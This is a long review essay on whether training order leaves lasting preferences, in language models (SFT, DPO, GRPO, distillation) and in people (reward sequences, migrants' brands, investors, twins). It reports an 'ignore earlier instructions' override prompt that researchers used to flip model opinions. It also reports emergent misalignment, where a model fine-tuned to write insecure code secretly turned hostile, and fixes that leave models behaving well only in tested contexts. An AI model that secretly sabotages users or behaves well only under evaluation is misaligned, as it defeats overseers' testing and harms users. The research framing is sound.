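A second round of SFT brought every copy to an even balance when between 40% and 60% of the new examples were Democratic. DPO left much more of the old leaning in place. A balanced corpus changed the copies little, and the most partisan ones needed a corpus in which the other side had a clear majority. On some paths that included GRPO, no mixture could restore the balance in certain copies.

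The training objectives explain much of this. SFT trains a model to reproduce the proportions in its examples. If half the examples give the Democratic answer to a question and half the Republican one, an ideally trained model becomes equally likely to give either, whatever it did before. DPO in its usual form instead adjusts the model's odds between two answers relative to the odds it had when the stage began. Suppose a share q of the training pairs prefer the Democratic answer to the Republican one. If training reached its exact optimum, the odds of a Democratic answer would become

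new odds = old odds × (q / (1 − q))^(1/β)

where β is a setting that limits how far the model moves. When q is one half, the multiplier is 1 and the model keeps its old odds exactly. With β at 0.1, a common choice, a model that favours the Republican answer by 99 to 1 needs a corpus that is 61% Democratic to become neutral. One that favours it by 4 to 1 needs only 53%. The formula also accounts for the exaggeration, since a corpus that is just 60% Democratic takes a neutral model to odds of about 58 to 1.

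Real training stops short of the optimum, so these figures only illustrate the pattern. Idealised preference training combines its stages by multiplication, so their order doesn't matter and no stage erases an earlier one.

GRPO has a different problem because the model learns nothing from a group of identical answers. If a model gives the Democratic answer 1% of the time, a group of eight sampled answers has about an 8% chance of including one. At 0.1%, the chance is below 1%, so the model's existing opinion becomes a learning trap because almost every group gives it nothing to learn from.

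The old leaning was hardest to remove on the paths that combined DPO and GRPO, especially the one that ended in GRPO. But these paths used the copy's original one-sided corpus in both stages before the last, while the shorter paths had only one such stage. Some of the extra persistence may therefore come from the additional one-sided training rather than from the combination of methods.

In these experiments, training order could matter even when the first opinion did not persist. After two rounds of SFT, the model's opinions followed whichever group's answers it learned last. A model that learned strongly Republican answers and then strongly Democratic ones ended up Democratic, while the reverse order would have left it Republican. Order mattered because the later answers overrode the first opinion, as with the fixed-rate learner. After DPO, the first opinion did persist, so it still influenced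 the model's answers when the later corpus was balanced.

### The same opinion with different histories

An opinion that has disappeared from a model's answers may still affect how the model responds to pressure. Liu and colleagues tested this by pushing each copy of Llama towards the answers of the group it agreed with less. They counted how many answers switched from matching the group it agreed with more to matching the other group.

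The table shows three of the five interventions, tested on copies of the model that ended up siding with Democrats. One was a prompt that told the model to ignore earlier instructions and give the Republican answer. Another scaled down the last training stage's changes to the weights. The third was further fine-tuning on Republican answers. The first figure in each cell is for two-stage paths and the second is for three-stage paths.

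| Leaning after the first stage | Flipped by a prompt | Flipped by scaling down the last stage | Flipped by further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14%, 11% | 1%, 6% | 26%, 28% |
| Neutral | 39%, 54% | 13%, 8% | 29%, 41% |
| Republican | 2%, 6% | 59%, 57% | 37%, 83% |

Copies that had started out neutral were the easiest to sway with a prompt. Prompts almost never swayed the copies that had switched from Republican to Democratic, but those copies were the easiest to change by altering their weights. A user who tested the switched copies only by arguing with them would have thought their new opinion especially secure.

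Scaling down the last stage brought back the old answers in copies that had switched, as expected, since the later training had produced the new ones. The fine-tuning result is more informative. After three stages, fine-tuning on Republican answers flipped 83% of answers in copies that had once given Republican answers, compared with 28% in copies that had given Democratic answers throughout. The earlier opinion seems to have remained easy to relearn after the copies stopped expressing it.

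The evidence for this is limited. The difference was much smaller after two stages (37% against 26%), and the tests in the table cover one model and one political divide. The Democratic category includes any copy that sided with Democrats more than 60% of the time, so copies with different histories may also have differed in how strongly they favored Democrats. The pattern was less regular among copies that ended up neutral. After three stages, fine-tuning flipped 84% of answers in neutral copies that had started Republican, but only 26% in those that had started Democratic.

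A model's training path also affected how strongly it passed on its opinions. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, a method called *distillation*. Liu and colleagues chose larger models with similar final opinions but different training paths and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering common sense, academic subjects and school mathematics. None of the questions concerned opinions about the groups. The smaller models trained on the answers still took on some of the larger models' leanings, for every training path and question set. The effect was largest when the larger model had trained with SFT and then GRPO, and smallest with SFT and then DPO.

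### How early a model's opinions form

Liu and colleagues gave their models contrary opinions on purpose, whereas Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied the effects of data that developers commonly use. They saved copies of four base models throughout post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on eleven topics, including immigration, abortion and climate change. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 92%.

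The models' positions changed quickly during supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. This probability was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, made it more supportive of immigration but hardly changed how often it gave neutral answers.

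Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was meant to teach opinions, but 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The models seem to have learned these positions while learning to follow instructions. A developer who chose one of the collections for its usefulness would also have influenced the model's opinions, perhaps without noticing.

The researchers next trained the models on two popular preference datasets, using DPO, PPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that does not compare the model with its starting point. They conclude that this stage changes values little or not at all, but only some of their results support this. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. Both shifts are larger than the 0.15 rise in support for immigration that Alpaca produced, which the researchers count as evidence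 that SFT sets values.

Preference training may have had less effect because the better and worse answers usually took similar positions and differed mainly in style. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues wrote new pairs of answers for 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. With these pairs, the results depended on the training method.

On immigration, DPO raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.53 when training favoured support, which the model already leaned towards after SFT. When training favoured opposition, the model moved only part of the way towards it. This would be expected if DPO multiplies the model's starting odds. SimPO raised the probability of support by 0.15. PPO changed it by at most 0.02, because in this setup it penalised the model for departing from its SFT version. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. Opinions set by SFT can therefore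 survive either because later data do not contradict them or because the training method limits how far the model can move from its SFT version.

Bhatia and colleagues note that a 2026 study of Google's Gemini models reports a similar pattern for safety behaviour, with SFT producing most of the change.

These experiments provide less evidence about opinions from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Base models, which have had no post-training, are hard to question. The three in Liu and colleagues' study chose the first option listed for at least 94.9% of the survey questions. This shows that they had not learned the answer format, but they may still have had leanings. Bhatia and colleagues got written answers from their base models but did not try to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later stages.

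Their results suggest that a base model's stated positions can change easily. The same model became more neutral or more supportive depending on which instruction data it was trained on, although neither dataset was designed to persuade it. Opinions on subjects that post-training doesn't cover could be more durable. A direct test would be to pretrain two models on texts with opposite opinions, give them identical post-training, and see whether their answers still differed.

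### The same examples in two orders

The strictest test of path dependence is to train copies of a model on the same examples in different orders. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, ran such a test with skills instead of opinions. They turned 110 papers on the control of movement into eight kinds of exercise, such as writing definitions, criticising methods and answering questions that combine two pieces of evidence. They trained one copy of each model on one kind of exercise and then another, and a second copy on the same examples with the two blocks reversed. They then tested both copies on a third kind.

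The researchers had already measured how much each kind of exercise helped or hurt performance on the others. Before the test, they recorded a prediction that a model would do better when the more helpful exercise came last, and by how much. They were right about the direction for definitions and criticisms. Models that practised definitions last scored 9.6 percentage points higher on questions that combined evidence than models that practised them first. The effect was similar in a smaller and a larger model.

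The prediction failed for the other four pairs of exercises. In three, the researchers could not tell whether order made any difference. In the fourth, putting the supposedly more helpful exercise last lowered the score by 5.5 points, the opposite of the predicted effect. With only three runs in each order, smaller effects would have been hard to detect. The study is still good evidence that order can matter, and that you can't tell which order is best just from knowing how useful each part of the training is.

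The learning rate also affected the result, as it did for the simple learners in the worked example. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, so later examples change the weights less. In Siboni and Rostami's experiment, this reduced the advantage of practising definitions last but did not remove it. The advantage was 9.6 points with the usual schedule and 15.1 points when they kept the rate constant.

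Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, asks whether a temporary training setting can have a lasting effect. Physicists call this dependence on a system's past settings *hysteresis*. Pollanen trained one set of models with DPO for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and another for 200 steps at β = 0.02 followed by 200 at β = 0.01. Both sets finished at β = 0.01, but the second did worse on short tests of logic and formatting.

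On logic, the first set gave right answers slightly higher probabilities than wrong ones, with an average score of +0.29, while the second set averaged −0.12. The p-value was 0.032 in a t-test and 0.0625 in a rank test, which makes fewer assumptions but cannot produce a lower value with five pairs of runs. The logic test had only three questions. *Sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, was the measure closest to a value. It also got worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

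The second set also trained for twice as many steps, and Pollanen reports no comparison with models that spent all 400 steps at β = 0.01. Longer training alone could have caused the decline. The interpretation of β is also uncertain. Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, but in the formula for DPO's exact optimum, a higher β keeps the model closer to where it started. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a lasting effect.

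### Past rewards and the speed of later learning

Training history can also affect how quickly a model learns something new. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapts a well-known experiment in which pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks, but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. When the dogs could later escape shocks by jumping a barrier, those that had been able to end the earlier shocks learned to do so, and most of the others did not.

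Schulz used pairs of identical copies of a small language model in place of dogs. Each copy played a game in which it chose A or B twice. One copy usually received a reward for choosing B and then A. The other received the same rewards at the same times, whatever it chose. Both copies then learned a similar game with new symbols. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had depended on its choices learned faster, earning an average of 4 percentage points more of the possible reward over the training period.

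The copies in the first experiment had also practised different choices, which could explain some of the difference. In a second experiment, Schulz fixed the choices in advance, so both copies trained on the same choices in the same order and received the same number of rewards. In one copy the rewards always followed B and then A, and in the other they followed choices at random. The first copy learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs, this time by 8.7 points.

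The difference seems to arise more because consistent rewards helped than because random ones hurt. Copies that received no rewards in the first game learned the next one about as fast as copies whose rewards were unrelated to their choices. The benefit was not always visible before training on the new game. For two of the four choice sequences the new game could reward, the faster learners started behind their twins but were ahead after four updates.

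This kind of history changed the speed of learning but not its result. In the first experiment, both copies reached the same performance after 16 updates. Speed could still matter for values, because developers do not train indefinitely and might stop before a slow learner's values had changed. But the results do not show that consistent rewards make a model easier to correct. When Schulz repeated the experiment with eight other starting models, the advantage was only 0.6 points when the new game rewarded the reverse of the old sequence, and could have been due to chance. This reversal is the case most like correcting a value, but every copy had also practised the reversed sequence in a separate exercise, which may have reduced the difference. The models were also very small and were learning button games.

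### Small changes with broad effects

Research on *emergent misalignment* suggests that a model's values are not hard to change by accident, even though opinions persist under ordinary preference training. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about politics, ethics or AI. Yet the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of unrelated questions, which the original model did not do.

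The effect depended on what the insecure code seemed to imply about the assistant writing it. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model wrote the same kind of code but did not become hostile on other subjects. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the sort of assistant that would secretly write insecure code, and not just how to write it. This is evidence against the idea that training on one subject doesn't affect values on others.

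Further research in 2026 found that common fixes for emergent misalignment can leave it dependent on context instead of removing it. A model might then behave well in the situations that its developers test and badly in others. Similarly, when the copies of Llama switched from Republican to Democratic answers, their new answers were stable under one kind of test and fragile under another.

*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tries to protect earlier training directly. It finds the directions in which a first stage, such as safety training, changed a model's weights the most, and restricts the next stage to directions at right angles to these. The maze-agent model shows why this might work, since training on a goal with entirely different features did not change the weights for the old features. The effects of two stages are harder to separate in language models. Lin and colleagues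 point out that a direction with almost no effect after the first stage can start to matter once later training strengthens it. They therefore also check how much a change in the new directions would alter the model's score on safety prompts, and limit the next stage accordingly.

### Opinions and goals

An early opinion is most likely to last when later preference training compares answers that agree on the issue, or when the training method keeps the model close to its starting point. It is least likely to last when the model is later trained to imitate contrary answers. Preference pairs that consistently oppose the opinion can also weaken or reverse it, but the stronger the opinion was, the more one-sided the pairs have to be. Emergent misalignment is the main exception, because values changed even though the later data did not mention them.

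Most of this evidence concerns models' answers to questions. A model that picks the Democratic answer in a survey may not favour Democratic policies when it drafts a budget or advises a voter. Models can also state a value but act on it only under some conditions. For example, a survey of o3's opinions about honesty might not have revealed how much its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded.

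The maze agents provided more direct evidence about goals because the experimenters watched what they pursued. Researchers could adapt the paired test proposed for those agents to language models. They would train two copies of a model in opposite orders, then train both identically until their stated opinions matched. The copies would then do tasks in which those opinions affected their actions, such as choosing which of several proposals to fund. If their choices differed more than those of copies trained in the same order with different random seeds, training order would have changed what the models pursued as well as what they said.

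## Does the order of rewards leave lasting preferences in people?

In short experiments, psychologists can control the order of rewards precisely. They give people the same small rewards in different orders and ask what they prefer a few seconds or a day later. To study effects that last years, economists compare people who now live side by side but have different pasts. These comparisons provide better evidence of persistence, but they rarely separate the effect of order from that of everything else in a person's history.

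### Streams of coins and good endings

Vestergaard and Schultz (2015), in *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, paid 61 men to judge streams of coins on a screen. The coins varied in size and appeared at about three per second, too fast for the men to add up. Each man had already bid on single coins in an auction, so the researchers knew roughly what each size was worth to him. In the main experiment, each man watched two streams and then picked the one he wanted.

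In one test, eight men chose between two streams of the same coins, one mostly rising in size and the other mostly falling. They picked the rising stream 78% of the time. They also chose between a long falling stream and a shorter rising one made from some of the same coins. They picked the longer stream, which was worth more, only 57% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance. When neither stream rose nor fell, they picked the longer one 79% of the time, so they could tell the lengths apart.

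A larger group chose the less valuable stream 29% of the time when the order of rewards favoured it, and 13% of the time when the order favoured the more valuable one. Bad choices cost them £1.77 on average.

Vestergaard and Schultz explain this with a running score, y, that leaks. After each coin, worth x, the score becomes

y ← (1 − a)y + x

This is the rule from the worked example, except that the learner adds the whole of each new reward instead of a fraction a of it, so a longer stream can build up a higher score. Among the men whose scores leaked, the average rate implies that a coin shown six seconds before the end counted about 61% as much as the last one. These men chose the worse stream 24% of the time. Eight others showed no leak and chose it only 10% of the time.

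Vestergaard and Schultz (2020) found a weaker effect in *Retrospective Valuation of Experienced Outcome Encoded in Distinct Reward Representations*, which repeated the task with 27 men. They chose the rising stream 63% of the time when both streams were equally long. In brain scans, activity in the amygdala accurately followed a stream's total value, while activity in the anterior insula reflected a penalty for decline, which suggests that the men had not simply lost track of the early coins. Those who chose better encoded the total more strongly, and those who chose worse encoded the penalty more strongly. Some of the men said they had noticed that large coins could come early or late and had tried not to let this affect them.

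Monkeys also prefer rewards that increase over time. Blanchard, Wolfe and colleagues (2014), in *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, gave three rhesus monkeys a sequence of juice squirts and then let them choose between a repeat of that sequence and a standard one. The monkeys valued squirts of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 units more than the same squirts in reverse. Impatience can't explain this, since an impatient monkey would want the largest squirt first. They also preferred 2, 2, 2, 8 to 2, 2, 2, 8, 1, although the second sequence contained more juice. When the researchers added a four-second wait before the choice, the monkeys found sequences with a high peak more attractive, so even a short delay can change which parts of an experience matter.

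Endings also matter in everyday experiences. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?*, combined many studies and found a correlation of about 0.58 between people's overall rating of an experience and the average of its most intense and final moments. Beginnings predicted the ratings less well. However, the average of all the moments predicted the ratings about as well, so the correlation does not show that people ignore the other moments.

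In *Preference-based serial decisions are counterintuitively influenced by emotion regulation and conscientiousness*, most participants preferred sequences that improved, but 17 preferred ones that got worse. Someone who liked experiences to end well might still choose to have a favourite item first when setting the order themselves. A taste for good endings therefore seems to depend on the task and may not be a stable trait.

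None of this shows that the preferences last. Vestergaard and Schultz used new streams in every trial, and the men chose within seconds of seeing them.

### First impressions and a night's sleep

With a longer experience, people can favour the beginning instead. *First impressions or good endings* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) reports nine studies in which a total of 569 people opened boxes of objects as if at a garage sale. Each box held 20 items, mostly junk such as an old alarm clock, with a few worth more, such as a nice lamp (Duke Today, *Yet Another Reason Why You Should Sleep on it*, 2024). All the boxes had the same total value, but the valuable items came at the start, in the middle, at the end or evenly spread. People earned real money from the boxes they chose.

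When people judged the boxes soon after opening them, they preferred those that started with the valuable items. Across the first six studies, Sinclair and colleagues found that people valued these boxes 0.41 higher than boxes that ended with the valuable items, and 0.36 higher than boxes that spread them evenly, on a scale where the right answer was $5. If the unit is dollars, the first difference is about 8% of a box's value. In a version that interleaved the boxes, the difference between having the valuable items at the start and at the end was only 0.20 and not statistically significant.

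This preference was not a learning trap. Sinclair and colleagues ran one version of the task that emphasised people's control and another that removed it, and the overvaluation did not differ significantly between them. Everyone also had the chance to see what was in each box, so the early items must have changed how people weighed the evidence rather than which evidence they received.

People were worse at remembering which objects were valuable when those objects had come first. The researchers suggest that the value became attached to the box instead of to the objects inside it. If so, we might expect the people who overvalued these boxes most to remember the objects worst, but an exploratory analysis found no such relationship.

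When people waited until the next day to judge, they no longer preferred early rewards. They liked boxes with a cluster of valuable items equally, whether the cluster came at the start, in the middle or at the end. Duke Today describes these choices as more rational, which is true in that early rewards no longer had an advantage. But all the boxes were worth the same, so if people still preferred clusters to an even spread, they were still misjudging value.

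A single running score could not explain the change, because nobody received new rewards overnight. People must have remembered the separate items, or the pattern they formed, and summarised them differently the next day. This fits a broader finding. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) analysed a large set of human choices and concluded that models need flexible memories of past events to predict those choices well, which casts doubt on models that only update an estimate of reward.

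In the last study, judging a box soon after opening it made the preference for early rewards persist. An early judgment may act as a precedent, like the first price in the anchoring experiments. If so, the order of rewards could have a lasting effect on someone who posts a restaurant review on the way home, but little on someone who first thinks about the meal a day later.

It isn't clear why the men watching coins favoured endings while the people opening boxes favoured beginnings. A stream of coins lasted less than seven seconds and left people with little more than a general impression. Each box held distinct objects, and the early ones may have established what kind of box it was. Other research has found an advantage for the first of several options, rather than for the first part of one experience. *First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012) found that people were more likely to choose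 the first of two products shown in quick succession. In the 2015 coin experiment, by contrast, only three men showed a clear bias towards the stream they had watched first.

### Migrants and the brands they grew up with

Researchers can study much longer periods by looking at people who move between states. In *The evolution of brand preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) combined purchase records from about 38,000 American households with a survey of where their members had lived. Brands of packaged goods such as coffee and mayonnaise vary widely in popularity between states. A migrant sees the same shelves, prices and advertisements as her new neighbours, so if she buys more of her old state's dominant brand than they do, the difference probably comes from her past.

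About 60% of the gap in brand purchases between the old state and the new one closed as soon as people moved, presumably because of what the local shops sold and promoted. Half of the remaining gap took more than 20 years to close, and some was still detectable 50 years after a move. For example, if a brand has 70% of the market in one state and 30% in another, migrants from the first state to the second would initially give it about 46% of their purchases, and about 38% after 20 years. Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that brand preferences account for 40% of the variation in market shares between places.

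The comparison is imperfect because people who move may differ from those who stay, and migrants may keep in touch with relatives who buy the old brand. We also can't tell from purchases whether migrants like the old brand more or just buy it out of habit. But it's hard to see how selection or family contact alone would produce a gap that shrinks steadily over several decades.

A later study, *Millennials and the Takeoff of Craft Brands* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and Joo, 2022), supports the idea that experience shapes these tastes. Younger Americans buy more craft beer than baby boomers do, and the study attributes about 85% of the difference to past experience, since many older drinkers had formed their habits before craft beer was widely available. The estimate depends on a model of how past purchases build up into a preference, so it is less direct evidence than the comparison of migrants with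 locals.

*Brand History, Geography, and the Persistence of CPG Brand Shares* (2009) provides some evidence about order itself. Bronnenberg, Dhar and Dubé studied six industries for which they knew which leading brand had entered each American city first. The earlier brand tended to have a larger market share, often many decades later, and people in that city tended to rate its quality more highly. This resembles the urn with two equally good options, where early draws influence the final shares most. But an early brand may have won better shelf space or kept advertising more heavily where it was strong, so the market could depend on order even if no individual shopper's taste did.

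### Tastes that cost calories

A brand preference does a shopper little harm if the alternatives are about as good. Atkin (2016), in *The Caloric Costs of Culture*, studied a preference that can do more harm. Indian states differ in their staple foods, and people who move between states tend to keep the diet of the state they left. A family from a rice-eating region may keep buying rice in a village where wheat provides more calories for the same money.

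Atkin compared migrants with neighbours who faced the same local prices. The migrants got fewer calories per rupee spent on food, and the gap was larger when their home diet was poorly suited to local prices and when both husband and wife had migrated. The worst-affected families, where both were true, would have consumed about 7% more calories if they had shared their neighbours' tastes.

The pattern makes some other explanations less likely. If migrants ate differently only because they were poorer or did lighter work, there would be no obvious reason for the gap to depend on how well their home foods matched local prices. They might not know how to cook the local staple, but this would explain less of the gap the longer they stayed, and cooking skills are part of what people learn from their early diet. Some of these families were also poor enough for the lost calories to matter, which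 is evidence that the preference is strong.

In an earlier paper, *Trade, Tastes, and Nutrition in India* (2013), Atkin argues that regional tastes form because children eat whatever is cheap locally and come to like it. When trade between regions raises the price of a local favourite, people who grew up on it gain less from trade than they would if their tastes adjusted to the new prices. This is a kind of order effect, since growing up with cheap rice and later facing expensive rice would have a different result from the reverse. But neither study follows people who ate the same two diets in opposite orders.

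### Investors and the returns they have lived through

In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2011) tested the common belief that people who lived through the Great Depression stayed wary of shares. They used American household surveys from 1960 to 2007 and calculated a weighted average of the annual stock-market returns each person had lived through. People who had lived through low returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of experienced returns raised the probability of owning shares by about ten percentage points.

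The researchers controlled for age and survey year, which rules out the explanations that older people are more cautious in general or that everyone is more cautious after a crash. The generations also did not always differ in the same direction. In the early 1980s, young adults had mostly known the poor markets of the 1970s, while older people also remembered the boom after the Second World War. By the late 1990s, young adults were the ones who had known mostly good markets.

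The weights show how early and recent years compare. For a person aged n, the return experienced at age j gets the weight

w_j = j^λ / (1^λ + 2^λ + … + (n − 1)^λ)

If λ is 0, every year of life counts equally, and a higher λ puts more weight on recent years. Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ from the data instead of assuming that childhood or recent years mattered most. At λ = 1.5, close to their estimates, the weights for a 50-year-old would be as follows.

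| Period of life | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| The most recent year | 5.0% |
| The single year 30 years before the survey | 1.3% |
| The last ten years | 43% |
| The first twenty years of life | 11% |

Recent returns therefore count for more, but old ones still count. The rule in the worked example gives the same weights if the learning rate is about 2.5 divided by age. At that rate, a new return moves a 30-year-old's average by about 8% of the surprise and a 50-year-old's by 5%. The learning rate shrinks slowly enough to meet the conditions of the Q-learning theorem, so any one year's return would stop mattering to someone who lived long enough.

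These weights also imply that order matters. Suppose that two 50-year-olds have lived through the same returns, except that one had a decade of returns 10 points higher than usual in her twenties and the other had it in her forties. That decade would raise the first woman's experienced average by about 1.8 points and the second's by about 4.3. This order effect comes from the fitted formula. No such pair exists in the data, because people in one country live through the same returns in the same sequence and differ only in when they were born.

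The study also leaves open whether people's preferences changed or only their beliefs. People who had lived through poor returns were more pessimistic about future returns, which would make them avoid shares even if their attitude to risk had stayed the same. Those who lived through a crash also often lived through unemployment and bank failures.

Later studies with more precise comparisons also show that bad experiences can have lasting effects. Knüpfer, Rantapuska and Sarvimäki (2017), in *Formative Experiences and Portfolio Choice*, studied Finnish workers whose industries and regions had suffered to different degrees in the country's depression of the early 1990s. Workers in the harder-hit industries and regions were less likely to own risky assets years later, even if their own income, employment and wealth had not suffered. In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (2019), Andersen, Hanspal and Nielsen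 found that Danes who had lost money in failed banks took fewer financial risks afterwards. Some of them had inherited their bank shares, so their losses did not simply reflect a taste for risky investments. Neither study tests whether the order of good and bad experiences matters.

### Twin studies of values

To estimate how far growing up in the same home makes people's values alike, researchers compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. Let r_I be the correlation in some value between identical twins, and r_F the correlation between fraternal twins. In the simplest version, researchers divide the differences between people into three parts:

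- genes: 2(r_I − r_F)
- shared upbringing: 2r_F − r_I
- individual experience and measurement error: 1 − r_I

For example, if the correlations were 0.45 and 0.25, genes would account for 40% of the variation, shared upbringing for 5%, and everything else for 55%.

Twito and Knafo-Noam (2020), in *Beyond Culture and the Family*, reviewed twin studies of values such as security, achievement and concern for others. They concluded that genes and individual experience account for most of the differences in people's values, and that shared upbringing usually accounts for little. People who think early rewards stop mattering rely on findings like these.

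The influence of a shared home may also fade with age. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes Over a Life Time*, found that shared surroundings explained much of the variation in children's and adolescents' political attitudes, and genes none of it. Genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among people who had left home. Barnea, Cronqvist and Siegel (2010), in *Nature or Nurture*, found a similar pattern among Swedish investors. Genes accounted for about a third of the variation in whether people owned shares and how much they invested in them. Family background influenced young investors, but this effect disappeared as they gained experience.

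These results are good evidence against the idea that parents can fix a child's adult values by rewarding the right behaviour, but they do not show that the home has no effect. Even if shared upbringing accounts for only 5% of the variation in a value, growing up in a home one standard deviation more favourable to that value would raise it by 0.22 standard deviations (the square root of 0.05). The estimates also apply only to the range of homes sampled, which rarely includes the most extreme.

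Twin studies show little about the order of experiences. Siblings in the same home have different friends, teachers and lucky breaks, and these come in different orders. If a boy joins a football team the year before a good music teacher arrives, and his twin joins the year after, researchers count any lasting effect of that difference as individual experience. But that category also includes measurement error and chance differences in development, so its size isn't evidence for path dependence.

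Twin studies miss some effects of experience entirely. Twins are the same age, and researchers usually adjust for age before comparing pairs, which removes most differences between generations. Malmendier and Nagel found a difference of this kind, so a twin study could find no influence of shared upbringing on investing even if everyone's attitude to shares depended on the markets they had lived through. Similarly, a study of twins who all grew up in one region would reveal little about regional tastes.

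Twin studies may count other effects of experience as genetic, because genes affect which experiences people find rewarding. The simple formulas can also underestimate the effect of shared upbringing when genes act in combination, because this lowers the correlation between fraternal twins.

A more direct test would compare identical twins whose experiences came in different orders, such as pairs who had lived in the same two regions in opposite orders and now lived in a third. The twins would share their genes and early home, so a consistent difference in their tastes would be much better evidence for path dependence than a large share of unexplained variation.

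### How long the effects last

| Kind of preference | Size of the effect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Streams of coins | People chose the rising one of two equal streams 63% to 78% of the time | Seconds, with no test after a delay |
| Boxes of objects | About 8% of a box's value | Gone the next day, unless people judged the box early |
| Packaged-goods brands | 40% of the gap between two states remained after a move | Decades |
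| Staple foods | Up to 7% of calories | Well into adult life |
| Shares | About ten percentage points in ownership | Decades, with recent years counting most |

Only the coin and box experiments isolate the effect of order in individual people, and the effects they found were either brief or not tested after a delay. The larger and longer-lasting effects come from differences in what people experienced as well as when they experienced it. The evidence for lasting path dependence in people is therefore weaker than the evidence that past experience has lasting effects.

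How long a preference lasts probably depends on whether people keep getting evidence about the alternatives. Someone who avoids shares still hears how the market is doing, so new returns can gradually outweigh old ones, as they did for the learner that took whatever reward came. A shopper who always buys the same coffee learns nothing about the others, and has little reason to try them if hers is good enough. Order might matter even more for careers and religions, since most people try so few, but none of these studies measures its effect there.

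## Do choices made on learned values earn the most reward later?

Families in India who kept their home diet after moving got fewer calories for their money, so acting on a lasting value can be expensive. A learner can also lose reward by acting on values that are recent and accurate. Choosing by a learned value earns the most later only if the option keeps giving the same reward and choosing it doesn't reduce what the learner can earn afterwards.

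### Options that pay less the more a learner chooses them

In melioration, a learner chooses whichever option has recently given the most reward per choice and ignores how the choice changes later rewards. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991) argue in *Melioration* that, as a result, many choices spread over time, such as how often to exercise or how much to save, are predictably poor by the chooser's own standards.

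Suppose a learner chooses repeatedly between A and B, and p is the fraction of its last ten choices that were A. Choosing A gives a reward of 7 − 5p, and choosing B gives 5 − 5p.

| Share of recent choices that went to A | A pays | B pays | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Half | 4.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| All | 2 | 0 | 2 |

A always pays 2 more than B, but the learner's average pay is

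p(7 − 5p) + (1 − p)(5 − 5p) = 5 − 3p

so it earns 5 per choice by always choosing B and only 2 by always choosing A. Each choice of A brings an extra 2 at once and then lowers the pay of each of the next ten choices by 0.5, for a net loss of 3. A learner that cares little about the future might still prefer A. With a discount factor of 0.8, the ten later losses count for only 1.8 in total, which is less than the 2 it gains now.

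Trying both options more often doesn't help, because the learner finds every time that A gives more reward. To do better, it has to treat its recent choices as part of its situation, and learn that having chosen A a lot is a bad situation. The convergence theorem for Q-learning covers a learner that does this, but not one that stores a single value for each option, because the reward from each option keeps changing.

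Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, report that rats and pigeons may lose between a quarter and a third of the available rewards in choices of this kind. The researchers then tested people on a computerised "money machine" that dropped coins from two hoppers. In the version closest to the example, every coin was worth one cent. Coins always fell two seconds sooner from one hopper, but choosing it lengthened the delay for both. People chose the faster hopper almost 80% of the time. When the trade-off was in coin value instead of delay, they chose the hopper with the larger immediate payoff only about 30% of the time.

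One possible explanation is that the screen showed the coin values as numbers, whereas people had to estimate the delays. Another is that people were impatient for the next coin. To separate the two, Herrnstein and colleagues ran a version in which each coin that fell was a loss, so that choosing the faster hopper out of impatience would slow the losses overall. People did slightly better in this version, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. The number of past choices that affected pay had a much clearer effect. People took the faster hopper 46% of the time when pay depended on their last three choices, compared with 85% when it depended on their last ten.

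Hints also helped, but only partly. With no hint, people chose the faster option in 86% of their later choices. A vague hint that repeated choices might affect the speed of payment reduced this to 73%, and telling people explicitly which option sped up payment from both reduced it to 40%. Only three of the 12 people who received the explicit hint came close to earning the maximum. Some who ignored it said that they hadn't fully believed it, or that the payments they were getting seemed to contradict it. In the group with the vague hint, people chose the faster option more often towards the end of the session than at the start, so their choices got worse with experience.

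Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013), in *Melioration as Rational Choice*, question whether these choices are irrational. They had 12 students make 800 choices each, with each choice paying either 2 cents or nothing. One option was always about 33 percentage points more likely to pay (for example, 100% against 67%), but choosing it lowered both options' chances of paying later. The students earned $7.72 on average. They would have earned about $10.67 by always choosing the option less likely to pay at that moment, and about $5.33 by always choosing the other.

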